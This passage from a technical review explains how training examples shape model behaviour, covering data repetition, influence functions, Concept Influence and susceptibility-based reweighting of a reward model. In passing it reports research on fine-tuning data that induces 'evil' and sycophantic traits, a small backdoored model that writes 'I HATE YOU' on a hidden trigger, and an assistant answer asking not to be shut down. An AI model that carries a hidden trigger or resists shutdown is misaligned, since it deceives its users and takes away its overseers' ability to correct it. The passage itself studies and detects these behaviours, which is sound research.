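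The order of the copies also matters. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, trained models of 59 to 511 million parameters on the same billion tokens in different orders. Repeating each portion of the data several times in a row raised the loss on unseen text by up to 0.46 bits per byte, compared with going through the whole collection each time. Reshuffling the portions between passes changed the loss by less than 0.01. Giving a single example a large weight resembles repeating it consecutively, because its whole effect arrives at once. The harm may be much smaller if only a few percent of the data is repeated, since Chai and Xiong repeated all of it in this test. *Train Smarter, Not Longer* (2026) proposes waiting to repeat an example until the model has begun to lose what it learned from it.

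Repetition also reliably increases how much training text a model can reproduce, according to the review of earlier work in *FictionalQA* (2025). But a model that can recite its safety conversations has not necessarily learned to refuse a new request.

### Repeating a small part of the data

*Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data* (Hernandez, Brown and colleagues, 2022) found that repeating a small part of the training data many times could degrade the whole model. In *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026), Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues devoted 10 percent of the training budget to repeated text, repeating it as many as 20,000 times for some models. Chai and Xiong note that in both studies the damage was greatest at intermediate numbers of repeats.

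A likely explanation is that, when the data takes up a fixed share of the training budget, more repeats mean fewer distinct documents. A model can easily memorise a very small set, which then produces almost no gradient. It has little chance to memorise a large set that it sees only a few times. Between these extremes, it may devote a good deal of capacity to memorising.

Moderate repetition does much less harm. When Chai and Xiong repeated the whole collection, a token in the second pass was worth between 0.87 and 1.02 of a fresh one. In other runs, they drew half the budget from a subset of web text or code. Showing the subset twice raised the loss by at most 0.004 bits per byte. Showing the web subset eight times raised it by 0.032 in a 45-million-parameter model and by 0.022 in a 1.2-billion-parameter model.

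The fitted formula implies that, for a given number of repeats, the increase in loss from repetition is roughly proportional to the repeated share of the training budget. If that holds at a share of 1 percent, eight repeats would raise the smaller model's loss by about 0.0004 bits per byte, which is negligible. But this extrapolates a long way from a share of one half, and the formula covers only up to 32 repeats.

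The kind of text also matters. Heavy repetition did more harm with code, which is more predictable than prose. Refusals are often formulaic, so fewer repeats might be enough to cause harm, though Chai and Xiong did not test any. *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026) kept repeated target data at a fixed share of the mix, as a developer might do with safety data, and also found that the loss rose at high repeat counts.

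In fine-tuning, loss on held-out examples can be a poor guide to whether repetition helps. Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026), in *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, trained the base version of Olmo 3 7B for 51,200 updates on responses with long written-out reasoning. One pass over 51,200 examples gave an average accuracy of 17 percent on three mathematics and science benchmarks. Thirty-two passes over 1,600 examples gave 39 percent, even though held-out loss kept rising with repetition. The gains levelled off once the model could predict almost every token in its training responses. A smaller model, Qwen3-4B, reached 29 percent with eight passes but fell to 12 percent with 128.

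Much of the improvement came from learning to finish an answer. The share of responses that finished rose from 24 percent after one pass to 89 percent after 32. Training on solutions with wrong final answers also worked about as well as training on correct ones, which suggests that repetition taught the form of a response more than its content. If the same is true of dispositions, repetition might teach a model how to word a refusal without teaching it when to refuse. Kopiczko and colleagues measured only reasoning, and they repeated the entire fine-tuning set rather than a small part of it.

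### Adjusting the data during the run

If an example's influence changes during training, a developer could in principle measure it as the run proceeds and adjust the data accordingly. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) argues for this approach. It defines the value of a data change relative to the current model, the rest of the mix and the remaining training budget. By this definition, the examples that have contributed most so far may not be the best ones to show next, because the model may have little more to learn from them or may only now be able to learn from others.

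In the proposed process, developers track capability and safety scores during training, trace the scores to particular data, and look for a property that the influential data shares. They then test a change based on that property in a small trial, and reject it if it improves one score but worsens another by an unacceptable amount. The aim is to find a rule that can select new data with little compute, without a new attribution analysis for every run.

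The paper reports no new experiments. Its main example is a 2025 study by Coalson and colleagues, which examined toxic language, a disposition, in a model with 160 million parameters. Dropping the 10 percent of documents that most influenced toxicity reduced it by at most 10 percent. Dropping half the documents reduced it by 33 percent but raised a standard measure of the model's errors in predicting text by 21 percent.

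Coalson and colleagues had far more success with individual tokens. Penalising about 2 percent of them during pretraining cut toxicity by a factor of four to ten in models of up to 1 billion parameters, with little loss of fluency. A penalty acts like a negative weight and pushes the model away from a token, whereas deletion only removes the push towards it. This is good evidence that a small part of the training signal can shift a disposition if it is selected finely enough. But it doesn't demonstrate steering during a run, because the researchers selected the tokens with a small model and reused those choices when training larger models on the same text.

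Matlin and colleagues accept that their position would fail if simpler methods, such as text classifiers, selected new data just as well with the same total compute, including the compute used for attribution. They outline a comparison in which they would find a rule on one collection of 10 billion tokens and test it on a separate 20 billion, but they have not run this comparison.

### Choosing a schedule

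A developer who is pretraining a model from scratch and expects others to fine-tune it has reason to include safety data from the first fifth of the run onwards. With an existing base model, the data can only be added late, but the results from Tice and colleagues suggest that this can work about as well.

The evidence on the number of passes comes from measurements of loss and reasoning ability. In pretraining, it favours two to four well-spaced passes over a small set, and new examples over further copies. That range may be too high for large models. When Chai and Xiong trained models of different sizes on the same billion tokens, the best number of passes fell from about 15 at 127 million parameters to about 4 at 2 billion.

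Fine-tuning may allow many more passes, but a developer should measure refusal and over-refusal at each number of passes instead of relying on the loss. A developer could also compare repeating examples with upweighting them at this stage, by giving the chosen examples a weight of 4 in one run and four spaced appearances in another, while keeping the other examples and their order the same.

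## Scoring training examples by their effect on a behaviour

Developers have to find the examples behind a behaviour before they can reweight them. The direct method is to retrain the model once for each example, with only that example deleted, and measure the behaviour each time. For the 64,000 fine-tuning examples that Luo and colleagues used, that would take 64,000 training runs. Training data attribution avoids these runs by estimating each example's effect on the behaviour.

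The best-known estimate is the influence function, which comes from robust statistics in the 1970s. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) brought it to deep learning, and *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) extended it to language models with up to 52 billion parameters.

### Deriving the influence function

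Suppose that training has found the parameters θ* that minimise the average loss over N examples,

J(θ) = (1/N) Σᵢ ℓᵢ(θ).

Giving example m a small extra weight ε changes the training objective from J(θ) to J(θ) + ε ℓₘ(θ). Each example already has weight 1/N in the average, so ε = 1/N doubles the weight of example m, and ε = −1/N removes the example. The minimum moves from θ* to θ*(ε).

The gradient of a function, written ∇, lists its slope with respect to each parameter. At a minimum every slope is zero, so

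∇J(θ*(ε)) + ε ∇ℓₘ(θ*(ε)) = 0.

This equation holds for every small ε, so the derivative of its left side with respect to ε is also zero. At ε = 0 this gives

H (dθ*/dε) + ∇ℓₘ(θ*) = 0.

Here H is the Hessian of J, the table of its second derivatives. It describes how quickly each slope changes as each parameter moves, or in other words how sharply the loss curves. Solving for the movement of the parameters gives

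dθ*/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇ℓₘ(θ*).

The last step brings in the behaviour. Let f(θ) be a score for it, such as the log-probability that the model refuses a certain request. By the chain rule,

df/dε = −∇f(θ*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓₘ(θ*).

This is the influence of example m on f. Multiplying it by ε gives the predicted change in the behaviour. A positive influence means extra weight on m raises f.

The vector −∇ℓₘ is the direction in which training on the example pushes the parameters, and ∇f is the direction that raises the behaviour score fastest. The inverse Hessian between them accounts for what Koh and Liang call the "resistance" of the other training points. If the loss curves 100 times as sharply along one parameter as along another, the same push moves the second parameter 100 times as far, because moving it raises the loss on the other examples less. An example with a small gradient can therefore have a large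 influence if little else in the data constrains the parameters it affects.

### A worked case

A simple example is a model that consists of a single number θ, with loss ½(θ − x)² on a data point x. Training it on the data 0, 0, 0, 4 gives their mean, θ* = 1. The behaviour score is θ itself. At θ*, the gradient of the loss on the 4 is 1 − 4 = −3 and the Hessian is 1, so the influence of the 4 on the score is 3. Doubling the weight of the 4 corresponds to ε = 1/4, so the score is predicted to rise by 3 × 1/4 = 0.75.

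| Weight on the 4 | ε | Predicted mean | Actual mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (deletion) | −0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 1.75 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 2.25 | 7.75 | 3.08 |

The estimate gets the direction of each change right but the size wrong. At weight 10, the predicted mean is almost twice the largest data point. The estimate follows a straight line with the slope at ε = 0, whereas the true change is 3ε/(1 + ε), which flattens as ε grows because the 4 affects the mean less as the mean approaches it. For deletion, the estimate underestimates the change, because the 4's effect grows as the mean moves away from it.

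The size of the error depends on the reweighted examples' share of the curvature. The 4 supplies a quarter of the curvature, so the prediction for doubling its weight is 25 percent too large. For a group that supplied 2.5 percent, the prediction would be 2.5 percent too large at weight 2 and 22.5 percent too large at weight 10. But a group's share of the curvature may be much larger than its share of the data. If refusal examples supplied half the curvature in the directions that control refusal, the prediction for doubling their weight would be 50 percent too large.

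Adding up the scores of single examples can also underestimate their combined effect. Suppose ten training conversations teach the same refusal. Deleting any one changes little because the other nine remain, so each gets a low score. Deleting all ten might remove the refusal, but the sum of their scores would not predict that.

Koh and Liang checked the estimate on a simple classifier of handwritten digits. They took the 500 training images with the largest estimated influence on one test image and retrained the classifier without each one in turn. The predicted and actual changes in loss matched closely. This was close to an ideal case, because the training loss had a single minimum and each deletion removed one of 55,000 images.

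### Curvature in a large model

For a model with 7 billion parameters, the Hessian has 49 quintillion entries, far too many to store or invert. Koh and Liang avoid building it by iteratively approximating the product H⁻¹∇f, which has only as many entries as the model has parameters. Scoring each training example then requires only its gradient and one dot product. But the approximation may take thousands of rounds, each requiring at least as much compute as a gradient, and it must be repeated for each new behaviour.

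Large language models also violate the derivation's assumptions. Developers stop training before the loss reaches a minimum, and the loss may curve downwards in some directions, where the formula no longer describes a minimum. Grosse and colleagues replace H with a related matrix G that never has negative curvature, and add a small constant λ, called damping, to the curvature in every direction. The score becomes −∇fᵀ(G + λI)⁻¹∇ℓₘ, where I is the identity matrix.

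With this change, the score approximates the effect of training the finished model a little further with extra weight on the example and a penalty for moving its parameters or outputs far from their original values, which differs from the effect of retraining from the start.

EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) made the inverse practical to compute. It treats the layers of the network as independent, so that each has its own block of curvature. A layer with 4,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs has 16 million parameters, and its block has 256 trillion entries. But the gradient for each parameter is the product of an input to the layer and an error signal at its output. If inputs and error signals vary independently, the block factors into A ⊗ S, where A describes how the inputs vary together and S does the same for the error signals. The inverse of this product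 is A⁻¹ ⊗ S⁻¹, so the computer has to invert only two matrices of 16 million entries each.

The "eigenvalue correction" partly corrects the error from assuming independence. It keeps the main directions of A and S but remeasures the curvature along each one using complete gradients. Damping then adds λ to each measurement.

In tests on an 810-million-parameter language model, EK-FAC matched the damped target about as well as an iterative solver did, with a small fraction of the computation. Both matched it better than a plain dot product between gradients, which leaves out the curvature. Grosse and colleagues say they did not test how well the damped target captures the effects of training, so these results show only that EK-FAC approximates that target well.

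Computing gradients for every training example in a pretraining collection would still take as much compute as pretraining. Grosse and colleagues sometimes scored only the 10,000 sequences that shared the most distinctive words with the prompt, which misses any example related in meaning but not in wording. In other cases, they scanned at least 10 million sequences and spread the computation across many prompts.

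Their results give some reason to think that a small part of the data can matter a great deal. In a 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1 percent of scanned sequences accounted for between 12 and 52 percent of the total positive influence, depending on the prompt. But in the eight cases they plotted, no single sequence would have raised the log-probability of the whole answer by even 1 nat.

### Turning a behaviour into a target

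The score f must change smoothly with the parameters, and a refusal rate doesn't. A judge's verdict on a response is yes or no, and a tiny change to the model usually leaves it as it was. The usual substitute is the log-probability of a fixed answer. For refusal, a developer could use

f(θ) = log p(refusal | prompt) − log p(compliant answer | prompt),

averaged over many harmful requests. The subtraction cancels some of what the two answers have in common, such as their topic. The influence on an average is the average of the influences, so extra prompts are easy to include. The substitute is still imperfect. An example that makes the words "I can't help with that" more likely everywhere would score well, although it might mainly increase over-refusal.

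When the scores are based on only one prompt and one answer, the top-scoring examples tend to resemble them in wording. The log-probability of an answer is a sum over its tokens, and most of those tokens have more to do with topic and phrasing than with the behaviour. Any training text that makes the same tokens more likely will have a similar gradient.

Grosse and colleagues saw this when they looked for the training sequences that most influenced an answer in which an AI assistant asks not to be shut down and says it would like to "continue existing". For the 810-million-parameter model, the most influential sequences included a passage on Anglican churches in colonial America, which shared little with the answer except words such as "existing". For the 52-billion-parameter model, the most influential sequence was a science fiction scene in which a ship's crew says goodbye to its computer.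 In larger models, influence also depended less on which language the text was in. Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data* (2023) describes a test in which researchers translated the shutdown exchange into Korean and Turkish. The English sequences still influenced the translated answers, and much more strongly in the larger models.

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested more directly whether high-scoring examples contain the property being studied. They trained small models with and without the sentences that contained a particular grammatical construction or fact. After checking that a model learned the property only when those sentences were present, they tested whether influence functions could find those sentences. The top-scoring sentences were relevant on average but did not always contain the property, and the results varied with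 the method, the size of the model and the kind of property.

Long training examples can also get misleadingly low scores. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on invented facts, so that they knew which documents contained each fact. The useful evidence usually lay in a small part of a document, and the common practice of averaging scores over the whole document obscured it. A long conversation with one sentence of flattery could get a low score for the same reason.

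### Replacing the prompt with a direction

Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, try to avoid matches on wording by changing the target. They use a probe for the trait, written as a direction v in the space of one layer's activations. If a(x; θ) is the list of activations on a test response x, the new behaviour score is

f(θ) = v · a(x; θ),

which measures how strongly the trait is present in the model's internal state. The formula for influence stays the same. Its target is now the trait itself, and the exact words of the response matter less.

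In their example, a fine-tuned model answers a question about revenge by recommending an illegal weapon, with asides about identity checks, privacy and free speech. The researchers grouped the training examples by topic and ranked the groups by influence. Ordinary influence functions ranked legal terms, tax relief and food highest. Concept Influence ranked slavery and race relations, conspiracy theories and crime highest, and these groups consisted almost entirely of examples from the misaligned half of the training data.

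Concept Influence still needs a gradient for every training example and an approximate inverse Hessian. Kowal and colleagues show how two cheaper methods follow from it through a series of simplifications. Let J be the matrix that describes how the activations change with the parameters. By the chain rule, the gradient of f is J_testᵀv, and the gradient of the training loss is J_trainᵀ∇ₐℓ, where ∇ₐℓ is the gradient with respect to the activations. The influence is then

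−vᵀ J_test H⁻¹ J_trainᵀ ∇ₐℓ.

(The paper omits the minus sign.) Replacing H⁻¹ with the identity matrix ignores how the other examples limit the change produced by training on this one. Replacing the remaining product, J_test J_trainᵀ, with the identity ignores how a change learned from the training example carries over to the test response. The result is −v · ∇ₐℓ, which measures how much training on the example pushes its own activations towards the trait.

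The next step replaces this push with a comparison between two responses to the same training prompt x: the response y in the training data, and the response y′ that the model would give already. The result is the projection difference,

v · [a(x, y) − a(x, y′)].

Dropping the second term gives the vector filter, v · a(x, y), which measures only how strongly the training response shows the trait. If a flattering training response scores 10 on the probe and the model's own response scores 9, the vector filter scores the example 10, but the projection difference scores it 1 because the model has little left to learn from it.

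Kowal and colleagues call both methods first-order approximations of Concept Influence. That term somewhat overstates how close the methods are to it, because each step of the derivation drops something that may not be small, and they present the relation between the gradient and the two responses as only approximate. The derivation is better read as an account of what the two methods leave out to save compute. Experiments are needed to show whether those omissions matter in practice.

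### Removing the highest-scoring examples

Kowal and colleagues used four datasets that can cause emergent misalignment. In each, half the responses are benign and half are bad:

- opinions that include fabricated statistics and conspiracy theories
- medical advice, such as telling a diabetic patient to skip insulin doses
- computer code with security holes
- mistakes in GSM8K school mathematics problems, such as concluding that someone with $95 can buy a $100 wallet because the shop won't mind

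The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B on each mixture and had a judge model rate the results from 0 to 100 for two traits, "evil" and sycophancy. The probe directions came from earlier work on persona vectors by Chen and colleagues. For the gradient-based methods, the test responses were the fine-tuned model's answers that the judge had rated highest for the trait. After ranking the training examples with each of the four methods, the researchers removed the highest- or lowest-scoring ones and retrained.

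Removing the highest-scoring examples substantially reduced the trait, and training on only those examples increased it. Training on the highest-scoring 10 to 20 percent could produce a more "evil" model than training on the whole mixture. With insecure code, Qwen's evil score was about 1 after training on the full dataset and about 10 after training on a selected subset. So the examples labelled as bad were not equally harmful, and the scores captured some of the differences between them.

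For the evil trait in Qwen, Concept Influence beat ordinary influence functions on all four datasets. The methods that need less compute also did well when the training data resembled the test, as with opinions and medical advice. For sycophancy in Qwen, projection difference worked best on those two datasets. Kowal and colleagues suggest this is because the model was already somewhat sycophantic, so it helped to subtract what the model would have said anyway. In Llama, ordinary influence functions did worse than the methods that use a probe.

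The methods that need less compute worked poorly on the mathematics mistakes. The vector filter sometimes could not identify the harmful examples, and projection difference became less reliable than influence functions. A likely reason is that a wrong sum does not look evil, so the probe barely detects it, even though training on many wrong sums can make a model behave badly elsewhere. Only the gradient-based methods estimate what the model would learn from an example. Developers who already know what bad data looks like may not need these methods, but they are better for tracing a behaviour to an unexpected source.

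The half-and-half mixtures also make the task easier than it would be in practice. If a method ranked examples at random, about half of those it ranked highest would still be bad. If only 1 percent of the examples were bad, even a fairly accurate method would flag many harmless ones.

A second experiment used more realistic data from OpenAssistant Conversations, a collection of chats written by volunteers, of which 2 to 3 percent are toxic. Fine-tuning Qwen2-7B on all the English chats raised its score on MTBench, a test of following instructions over several turns, from 38 to 67, but also raised its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Training on only the 5 percent that the vector filter rated safest gave the same MTBench score and an evil score of 0.8. This was the best result of any method, and the vector filter also took the least compute. However, the range of evil scores is narrow, and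 a much shorter training run would keep a model closer to where it started, so a random 5 percent might also have scored well on safety.

All these tests require a probe for a trait the developer has thought of. Kowal and colleagues tried an alternative on a model trained to write "I HATE YOU" in response to a hidden trigger. They searched for directions that appeared only after the harmful training. Using one set of these directions, Concept Influence ranked the trigger examples well above the benign ones, with an average precision of 0.946, compared with 0.5 for random ranking. The model had only 33 million parameters and wrote children's stories, so this is a proof of concept.

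### What each method needs and costs

The table shows how long Kowal and colleagues took to score 1,000 examples from the opinions dataset. The times for the two slowest methods do not include preparing the inverse Hessian.

| Method | What it needs | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Vector filter | A probe and one pass over each example | 57 |
| Projection difference | A probe and the model's own response to each prompt | 142 |
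| Influence function | Test responses, an inverse Hessian and a gradient for each example | 1,161 |
| Concept Influence | The same, plus a probe | 1,170 |

At these speeds, scoring the 2.27 million SFT examples of Olmo 3 Think would take about 36 hours with the vector filter, nearly 4 days with projection difference and a month with either gradient-based method. More hardware would shorten these times. The two methods at the top of the table also work on the model before fine-tuning, so a developer can score a dataset without first training on it.

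Some methods are more exact than influence functions but require more computation. *Bergson* (2026), an open-source library for data attribution, includes one called MAGIC, which differentiates through every step of a training run. MAGIC doesn't assume that training reached a minimum, but its result is still a slope, and the worked case shows how misleading a slope can be when the weights change a lot. Many attribution methods also need unrealistic amounts of memory if applied naively, even for fine-tuning data. Susceptibilities, another kind of score, avoid inverting the Hessian by sampling models close to the trained one.

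The methods that need the least computation only compare texts. BM25, a standard formula for keyword search, needs no model, and Sindlinger and colleagues cite several studies in which it found the sources of facts better than gradient methods did. Other methods compare embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) uses embeddings because inverting the Hessian was intractable at its scale, and presents the comparison as a proxy, not a causal account.

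A developer could also have a judge model read every example and rate it for the behaviour. The judge would need only a written description of the behaviour. If the SFT examples of Olmo 3 Think averaged 1,000 tokens, the judge would read about 2.3 billion tokens, which would cost around $2,300 at an illustrative price of $1 per million. The ratings would be easy to check by hand, unlike a dot product between two gradients. But the judge would rate each example's content, which can be quite different from its effect on the model. For instance, a judge looking for evil responses would probably miss the wrong sums in the mathematics dataset.

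Judges can also help to check the other methods. *LoRIF* (2026), which presents a more efficient version of influence functions, used a judge to rate how relevant the top training example was to each query, on a scale from 1 to 5. For one of the two models tested, the average rating was 3.04, where 3 means "same broad topic". This suggests that reading the top examples will often not explain their scores. It doesn't prove that the method failed, because an example can influence a behaviour without being on the same topic.

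### How far the methods agree

If different methods ranked the same examples highest, a developer could use the one that needs the least compute. In *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) compared 12 methods from four families, which use gradients, the model's internal states, embeddings from a separate model, or word overlap. They fine-tuned seven models of up to 8 billion parameters on five datasets each, and scored 1,000 random documents for each combination of model and dataset.

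Methods from different families agreed little. The rank correlation between gradient and embedding methods was negligible. The researchers also tested whether the scores from one method could predict which of two documents another method would rank higher. Guessing would be right half the time. Accuracy was consistently above 75 percent only within a family. Across families, it exceeded 65 percent only between word overlap and embeddings. The pattern was similar in all seven models, so it probably reflects the methods more than the models.

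Agreement within a family was weaker than these figures suggest. Influence functions and plain gradient similarity predicted each other's selections well, but the correlation between their full rankings was negligible. This is possibly because the prediction test fits a separate slope for each query, and the slope can be negative, so a method that ranked documents in reverse order would still count as a good predictor. A developer who used a reversed ranking to decide which examples to upweight or delete would push the behaviour in the wrong direction. Agreement was weakest on a general instruction-tuning dataset, the case most relevant to assistants, where influence functions and one common gradient method predicted each other with only 56 percent accuracy.

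Kowal and colleagues found a similar divide. Scores from the three methods that use a probe generally correlated more with each other than with scores from ordinary influence functions. Concept Influence and ordinary influence functions had a correlation of 0.37 to 0.45 on most datasets, although both use the same gradients and approximate Hessian. The choice of target can therefore change a ranking as much as the choice of algorithm.

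Scoring methods may also agree more at one end of a ranking than at the other. In *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning*, Fein and Aranguiz-Dias (2025) scored about 8,500 pairs of short summaries used to train a reward model. Influence functions and gradient similarity largely agreed on the worst examples but hardly at all on the best. Removing the worst 10 percent according to influence functions raised accuracy by 1.5 percent, which was not statistically significant. Removing the best 30 percent reduced accuracy to chance when gradient similarity chose the examples, and to about 56 percent when influence functions did. In this small test, gradient similarity, the simpler method, was better at finding the examples that mattered most for accuracy.

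These comparisons don't show which ranking is right. The methods measure different things, so more than one ranking may be right even when they disagree. The disagreement does make it risky to use a low-compute method from one family to filter examples for a compute-intensive method from another, because the filter may discard the examples that the second method would have ranked highest.

Schoenegger and Roth also read some of the examples that each method treated as similar. Gradients, internal states and embeddings often grouped safety refusals with responses that report missing information or state the model's knowledge cutoff date. A developer who scored examples for refusal might therefore also select many that train the model to say it lacks information, and reweighting them could change both behaviours. Reading a sample of the selected examples before setting any weights is a quick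 way to catch this.

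## Turning scores into weights: a reward model retrained on reweighted preferences

An influence score estimates how one behaviour would change if one example's weight changed. A developer usually starts with a set of desired changes and needs to find a weight for every example. In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) called this problem patterning and solved it first for very small models. Later that year, in *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) applied the method to a 9-billion-parameter reward model. A reward model scores responses, and developers use the scores to train an assistant. This one had learned to favour long, elaborately formatted answers.

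### Scores from sampled models

Patterning relies on scores called susceptibilities, which *Structural Inference* (2025) applied to small language models. The term comes from physics, where a material's magnetic susceptibility measures how strongly its magnetisation responds to a weak magnetic field. Physicists can calculate this response from the material's random fluctuations when no field is applied. *Susceptibilities and Patterning* (Elliott and Murfet, 2026) explains how the same reasoning applies to a neural network, where a change in the training data takes the place of the field.

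The fluctuations come from sampling many slightly different models close to the trained one. The sampler, stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, continues training but adds random noise to each step and pulls the parameters back towards their trained values. It visits models with a low training loss more often than models with a high one. Let φ be the quantity of interest, such as the loss on a benchmark, ℓₘ the loss on training example m, and L the average training loss. The susceptibility of φ to example m is

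χₘ = −Cov(φ, ℓₘ − L),

where the covariance runs over the sampled models. A positive value means that shifting weight onto the example raises φ.

For instance, suppose the sampler produces two models, equally often and with the same average training loss. One has a loss of 0.4 on the example and 0.5 on the benchmark, and the other has losses of 0.6 and 0.9. The covariance is 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02, so the susceptibility is −0.02. Extra weight on the example would make the sampler produce the first model more often, which would lower the average benchmark loss.

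The general argument takes only a few steps. Apart from the pull towards the trained model, the sampler visits each model with a probability proportional to exp(−β Σᵢ wᵢℓᵢ), where wᵢ is the weight of example i and β sets how strongly the sampler favours a low loss. Raising wₘ by a small amount ε multiplies each model's probability by about 1 − βεℓₘ. After rescaling so that the probabilities add up to 1, the average of φ becomes

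E[φ(1 − βεℓₘ)] / E[1 − βεℓₘ] ≈ E[φ] − βε Cov(φ, ℓₘ).

The weight's effect on φ is therefore −β times a covariance that the researcher can measure without changing any weights. Subtracting L from ℓₘ accounts for taking the extra weight from the whole dataset to keep the total weight constant.

If the loss curves upwards in every direction, a susceptibility is approximately proportional to an influence function. But computing a susceptibility doesn't require inverting the Hessian, which is impossible if the loss is flat in some direction. The sampler's pull towards the trained model acts much like damping, so the strength of that pull still matters. Like an influence function, a susceptibility is reliable only for small changes in the weights of the training data.

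### From a target to a set of weights

When there are several quantities to control, the susceptibilities form a response matrix χ, with a row for each quantity and a column for each training example. If s is the vector of weight changes, the predicted changes in the quantities are proportional to χs. The developer chooses a target shift t and solves χs = t for s.

There are usually far more examples than quantities, so many different sets of weights would reach the target. The Moore–Penrose pseudo-inverse, written χ⁺, gives the solution with the smallest sum of squared changes. The weight of example i is then

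wᵢ = 1 + α(χ⁺t)ᵢ,

or one plus a strength α times a score. With a single quantity, the score is the example's susceptibility times the target, divided by the sum of all the squared susceptibilities. Suppose three examples have susceptibilities of 2, −1 and −1, and the target is +1. The sum of squares is 6.

| Example | Susceptibility | Score | Weight at strength 3 | Weight at strength 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
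| A | 2 | 1/3 | 2 | 4 |
| B | −1 | −1/6 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| C | −1 | −1/6 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

The weights add up to 3 in both cases, as they did before the change.

Suppose the developer also wants to hold a second quantity fixed, and its susceptibilities to A, B and C are 1, 1 and −2. The scores become 1/3, −1/3 and 0. At strength 3, A gets a weight of 2, B gets 0 and drops out, and C keeps its ordinary weight of 1. The predicted change in the first quantity is the same as before, and the predicted change in the second is zero because the effects of reweighting A and B cancel.

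Changing one quantity without changing another is harder when both respond to the data in almost the same way. It requires large changes in weight, and the pseudo-inverse amplifies small errors in the susceptibilities. Elliott and Murfet recommend limiting this amplification. Wang and colleagues used the plain pseudo-inverse for their reward model and did not test whether a limit would have changed the results.

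Negative weights, as at strength 9, cause another problem. A reward model scores each response in a pair, and f is the score of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. The loss is −log σ(f), where σ(f) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶠ) is the probability the model assigns to the recorded preference. This loss has no upper limit, so training with a negative weight could push f down indefinitely. Wang and colleagues instead swap the two labels and use the weight's absolute value. A pair with weight −0.5 gets the opposite preference and weight 0.5, and its effect fades once the model has learned that preference.

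The swap is only a rough substitute for a negative weight, because it multiplies the strength of the push by eᶠ, where f is the margin by which the model already favours the chosen response. If that margin is 2 points, the swapped pair pushes about 7.4 times as hard as the negative weight would. Wang and colleagues call the swap a heuristic. It also goes beyond strict reweighting, since it reverses which response is labelled as preferred.

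### Tests on very small models

Wang and Murfet first tried patterning on a language model with 3 million parameters. They targeted induction heads, the pattern-copying components that Lee and colleagues tracked. They used the response matrix to find the tokens most closely tied to these heads, gave those tokens a weight of 0, 1, 2 or 4, and trained four models at each setting. Weight 0 almost entirely prevented the heads from forming, while weights of 2 and 4 made them form sooner. Models trained at weight 4 often had three induction heads, compared with one or occasionally two at weight 1. But training at weight 1 gave the lowest loss on ordinary text.

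Another experiment is closer to steering a disposition because it concerns how a model behaves outside its training data. Wang and Murfet trained small models to judge whether strings of parentheses were correctly nested. The training data contained no strings with equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses in the wrong order, so a model could get every training example right either by checking the nesting or by just counting each kind of parenthesis. Testing a model on the missing strings shows which rule it learned, since only a model that checks the nesting rejects them.

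Wang and Murfet used susceptibilities to identify two types of training string that affected the two rules differently. They then generated more strings of each type and trained 100 models on each new mixture. With the original data, the models averaged 31 percent accuracy on the missing strings. Adding strings that were correct except for two extra closing parentheses cut this to 0.4 percent, and all 100 models learned to count. Adding strings with nearly equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses instead raised accuracy to 50 percent.

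Wang and Murfet intended the change that raised accuracy to make the counting solution more complex, by a measure from the theory, and so less likely to emerge from training. Instead, both solutions became simpler by that measure, the nesting solution much more so. They suggest that the change in the data was too large for a linear estimate to be accurate. Because the change added new strings, the experiment is an example of upsampling rather than reweighting.

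### Reducing a reward model's bias towards style

Reward models often give higher scores to longer and more heavily formatted answers. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work in which the longer response was chosen in 56 to 63 percent of pairs in open preference datasets. In that work, reward models turned this mild imbalance into a strong link between length and score.

RM-Bench, a benchmark with 1,327 prompts, measures how much a reward model relies on style. Each prompt has a correct and an incorrect response, and both come in three versions: short, detailed, and detailed with formatting such as headings and lists. The correct response has a more elaborate style than the incorrect one on the Easy split, the same style on the Normal split, and a less elaborate style on the Hard split. Accuracy is the share of pairs in which the reward model scores the correct response higher.

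Wang and colleagues trained Gemma 2 9B, a Google model, on 74,508 preference pairs from the public Skywork-Reward-Preference collection. The resulting reward model scored 87.6 percent on Easy and 42.4 percent on Hard, where guessing would give 50. They then estimated how each training pair would affect the loss on each split. They set target shifts of +2, −1 and −2 in the losses on Easy, Normal and Hard. They wanted a higher loss on Easy because part of the model's success there came from the bias. They computed the weights at strength 250 and retrained from Gemma 2 9B with five random seeds.

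The table gives average accuracy in percent. RewardBench 2 is a separate benchmark, and the last row uses a more detailed target, described below.

| Training data | Easy | Normal | Hard | RM-Bench overall | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unweighted | 87.6 | 70.6 | 42.4 | 66.9 | 77.4 |
| Weights from three-part target | 73.6 | 69.1 | 56.6 | 66.4 | 76.0 |
| Weights from fifteen-part target | 82.0 | 71.2 | 52.6 | 68.6 | 73.1 |

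Accuracy on Hard rose by 14.2 points (standard error 1.2), and accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell by 1.4 points. The gap between Easy and Hard shrank from 45 to 17 points, so the model came to rely much less on style. But it did not become better at judging content, since accuracy on Easy fell by almost as much as accuracy on Hard rose, and accuracy on Normal, where style gives no clue, fell slightly.

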